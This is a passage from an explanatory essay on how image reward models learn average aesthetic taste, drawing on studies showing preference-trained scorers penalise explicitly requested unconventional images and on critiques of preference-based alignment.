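When β is close to 0, a choice has almost no influence on the scores. An AI judge estimates the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and β falls as D rises:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

k controls how sharply β falls as D increases, and θ controls where it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, β is 0.95 when D is 0.2 and 0.05 when D is 0.8.

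The method made models less likely to choose biased answers, even when the training data favoured those answers three to one. But Horter and colleagues used questions with a correct answer, such as whether a politically active woman is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The first option must be at least as likely. No such rule determines whether a museum label biases Ruth or informs her, so the AI judge's developers would have to decide that in advance.

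Modelling each rater separately preserves unusual tastes, but a few answers from one person are noisy. Statisticians therefore pull each person's estimate towards the group's. In Hönekopp's first experiment with faces, the variance was 0.694 for private taste and 0.387 for noise. If Ruth rates a face two points higher than shared taste and her usual strictness would predict, the best estimate of her private taste for it is 2 × 0.694/(0.694 + 0.387), or about 1.3 points. If she gives the same rating again independently, the estimate rises to about 1.6. If the museum label affected both ratings, the estimate of her taste would include the label's effect.

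Xu and colleagues recommend that developers publish every rater's answers and keep the disagreement in the data, so that a reward model can learn that people are divided over a picture. Where someone has to make a single decision, Xu and colleagues suggest recording the reasons on each side, as courts do with dissenting opinions. This approach leaves it to whoever uses the data to correct for error in the answers.

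### How image scorers learn average taste

An image scorer is a reward model that takes a picture, usually with the text the user typed, and returns one number. Developers train it on choices or ratings pooled from many people, typically without data on who made each judgment, so a picture's score is the same for everyone. If 60 out of 100 people prefer a glossy sunset to a grainy one, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is log(60/40), or 0.41. Even with this small difference, a generator trained hard to raise the score will produce glossy sunsets nearly every time, although 40 of the 100 people preferred the grainy one.

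Pooling also loses information about how much people care. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that standard RLHF with many raters is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every alternative they rank below it. Because only rankings count, forty people who detest glossy sunsets have no more influence than forty who are nearly indifferent to them.

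In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user wants something unconventional. They had an AI model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for qualities that people usually dislike. One asked for a dim street with a barely visible red bus, evoking loneliness and anxiety. Image generators produced one picture from each version, and a large AI model decided which picture fitted the rewritten caption better. Its decisions agreed well with those of human judges (a kappa of 0.80). Guo and colleagues then gave each scorer the rewritten caption and both pictures.

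| System | Trained on human preferences | Gave the better-fitting picture the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 96.5% |
| CLIP | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| HPS, first version | Yes | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| MPS | Yes | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP measure only how well a picture matches a text, and several of the scorers are built on them. Their good results suggest that the captions weren't too hard to understand, and that preference training made the scorers worse at judging whether a picture fits its caption. HPSv3 did worse than chance, but PickScore did as well as GPT-5-Chat, the general AI model used for comparison (85.3%), so Guo and colleagues go too far in describing reward models in general as very poor at this task. The published accuracy figures also imply that the less attractive picture was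 the right answer in about nine out of ten pairs or more. The test therefore mostly measures how readily a scorer accepts an unattractive picture, and hardly checks whether it would reject one that didn't fit the caption.

Training on aesthetic scores affected the generators too. Asking Flux Dev for unattractive qualities lowered a picture's HPSv3 score by 3.2 points on average. The drop was only 1.1 points for DanceFlux, a version of Flux Dev trained partly on an aesthetic scorer, and about 64% of its pictures were no closer to the unconventional request than the ordinary pictures were. Similar training reduced the drop for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 5.2 points to 2.8.

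The exceptions show that this isn't inevitable. Google's Nano Banana made attractive pictures by default, but its scores fell by 9.4 points when the caption asked for something else. Flux Krea, which its developers trained on their own taste instead of a general standard, followed the unconventional captions better than any other Flux model tested.

Guo and colleagues also scored real artworks. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while AI-generated pictures that it rates highly often get 10 to 15. About 10,000 other artworks also scored lower than AI-generated images. The scorers were trained mainly on photographs and AI images, so paintings were unlike most of their training data. The low score for *The Scream* may still be accurate about beauty, because a painting can be important without most people finding it beautiful. The score becomes a problem if developers treat it as a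 measure of artistic value, or train a generator with it for making expressionist pictures.

Developers can reply that pleasing most people is a sensible default. Guo and colleagues accept this when the user hasn't asked for anything different, but object when the default overrides an explicit request. They argue that qualities such as darkness or negative emotion are artistic choices, not technical flaws.

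### Predicting what one person wants

A scorer that has learned average taste perfectly will still be wrong about the 40 people who prefer the grainy sunset. For abstract paintings, the noise ceiling, or highest expected correlation with one person's ratings, was 0.44 for a predictor that knows only shared taste. HPSv3's developers measured both people's average preference and how much they disagreed but, as Guo and colleagues point out, still trained the scorer to predict general preferences. To predict Ruth's preferences better, a scorer needs some of her own answers and then has to work out which feature of the pictures she was responding to.

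When a person's choices fit both a value and a superficial feature, general AI models tend to base their predictions on the feature. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who explain treatments at length, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant might conclude that the patient values clear explanations or wants a family doctor. In the experiment, nine models saw up to 40 choices by a fictional user in which a moral value always went together with a superficial feature, such as formal language. The models then predicted whether the user would choose an option with the value or one with the feature. They predicted the option with the value only 30% of the time on average. Explicit instructions to follow the value raised that figure, but it stayed below 50%.

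As in the museum label example, the user's earlier choices fit both explanations equally well. Treating the value as the right answer is a normative assumption. It is reasonable when the alternative is formal language, but Ruth may care about a picture's surface itself. If she always chooses calm blue landscapes, she may be choosing them for the calm or for the color.

### Relying less on preferences, or asking better questions

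A preference for one picture over another doesn't include the reasons for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this makes preferences a poor target for AI systems. People construct preferences from reasons and from values such as beauty, humour and health, and a system without information about those reasons can't determine how someone would want their choices to extend to a new situation. Two options can also be so different that neither is better, but they aren't equally good either, and a single score can't represent this.

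Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their role and agreed on by the people they affect. Elicited preferences would then be evidence about those standards. They point out that RLHF already works partly this way, because labellers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would want it themselves. For an image generator, a reasonable standard would be to make what the user asks for and use average taste only where the request leaves a choice open. Developers could adopt that rule without measuring taste any more accurately.

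But someone still has to find out which standards people accept, and their answers can contain the same errors as beauty ratings. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that question order changes how people assess their own values, and that hearing an argument for one of two choices sometimes changes people's minds about which is rational.

Researchers can fill in some of the missing assumptions by asking better questions. A researcher could show Ruth her ratings of 6 and 4, explain that the label made the difference, and ask whether the label should count. If she says no, that is a reason to reject the third row of the table. She may be mistaken about herself, but her reply is evidence on a point that more ratings could not settle. Xu and colleagues similarly recommend collecting ratings, comparisons and written descriptions together, since each provides information that the others don't.

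Better questions are probably enough for choosing a poster. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward models for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another, and Ruth can always take down a poster she dislikes. An assistant that makes many kinds of decisions for her over several years is a harder case, since her tastes will change in that time, perhaps partly because of the assistant.
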